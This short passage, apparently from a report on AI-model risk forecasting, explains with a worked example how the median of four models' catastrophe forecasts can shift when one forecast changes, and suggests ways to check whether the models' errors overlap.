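The median of four forecasts can also shift when only one model's forecast changes. Suppose the forecasts are 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, which gives a median of 6%. If the third forecast drops to 4.5% the next week, the median falls to 4.75%. In the weeks after the launch, Harford reported a figure below 5% for 2050, while the chance of a catastrophe from any cause was still 8.5%. A drop of that size could reflect new evidence, or one model's use of different articles.

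Researchers could measure how much the models' errors overlap by comparing their forecasts on resolved questions. If the models usually err in the same direction, the institute could add models from other developers or give less weight to similar ones. It could also run some models without access to published risk estimates, to see how much of the models' agreement comes from those estimates.
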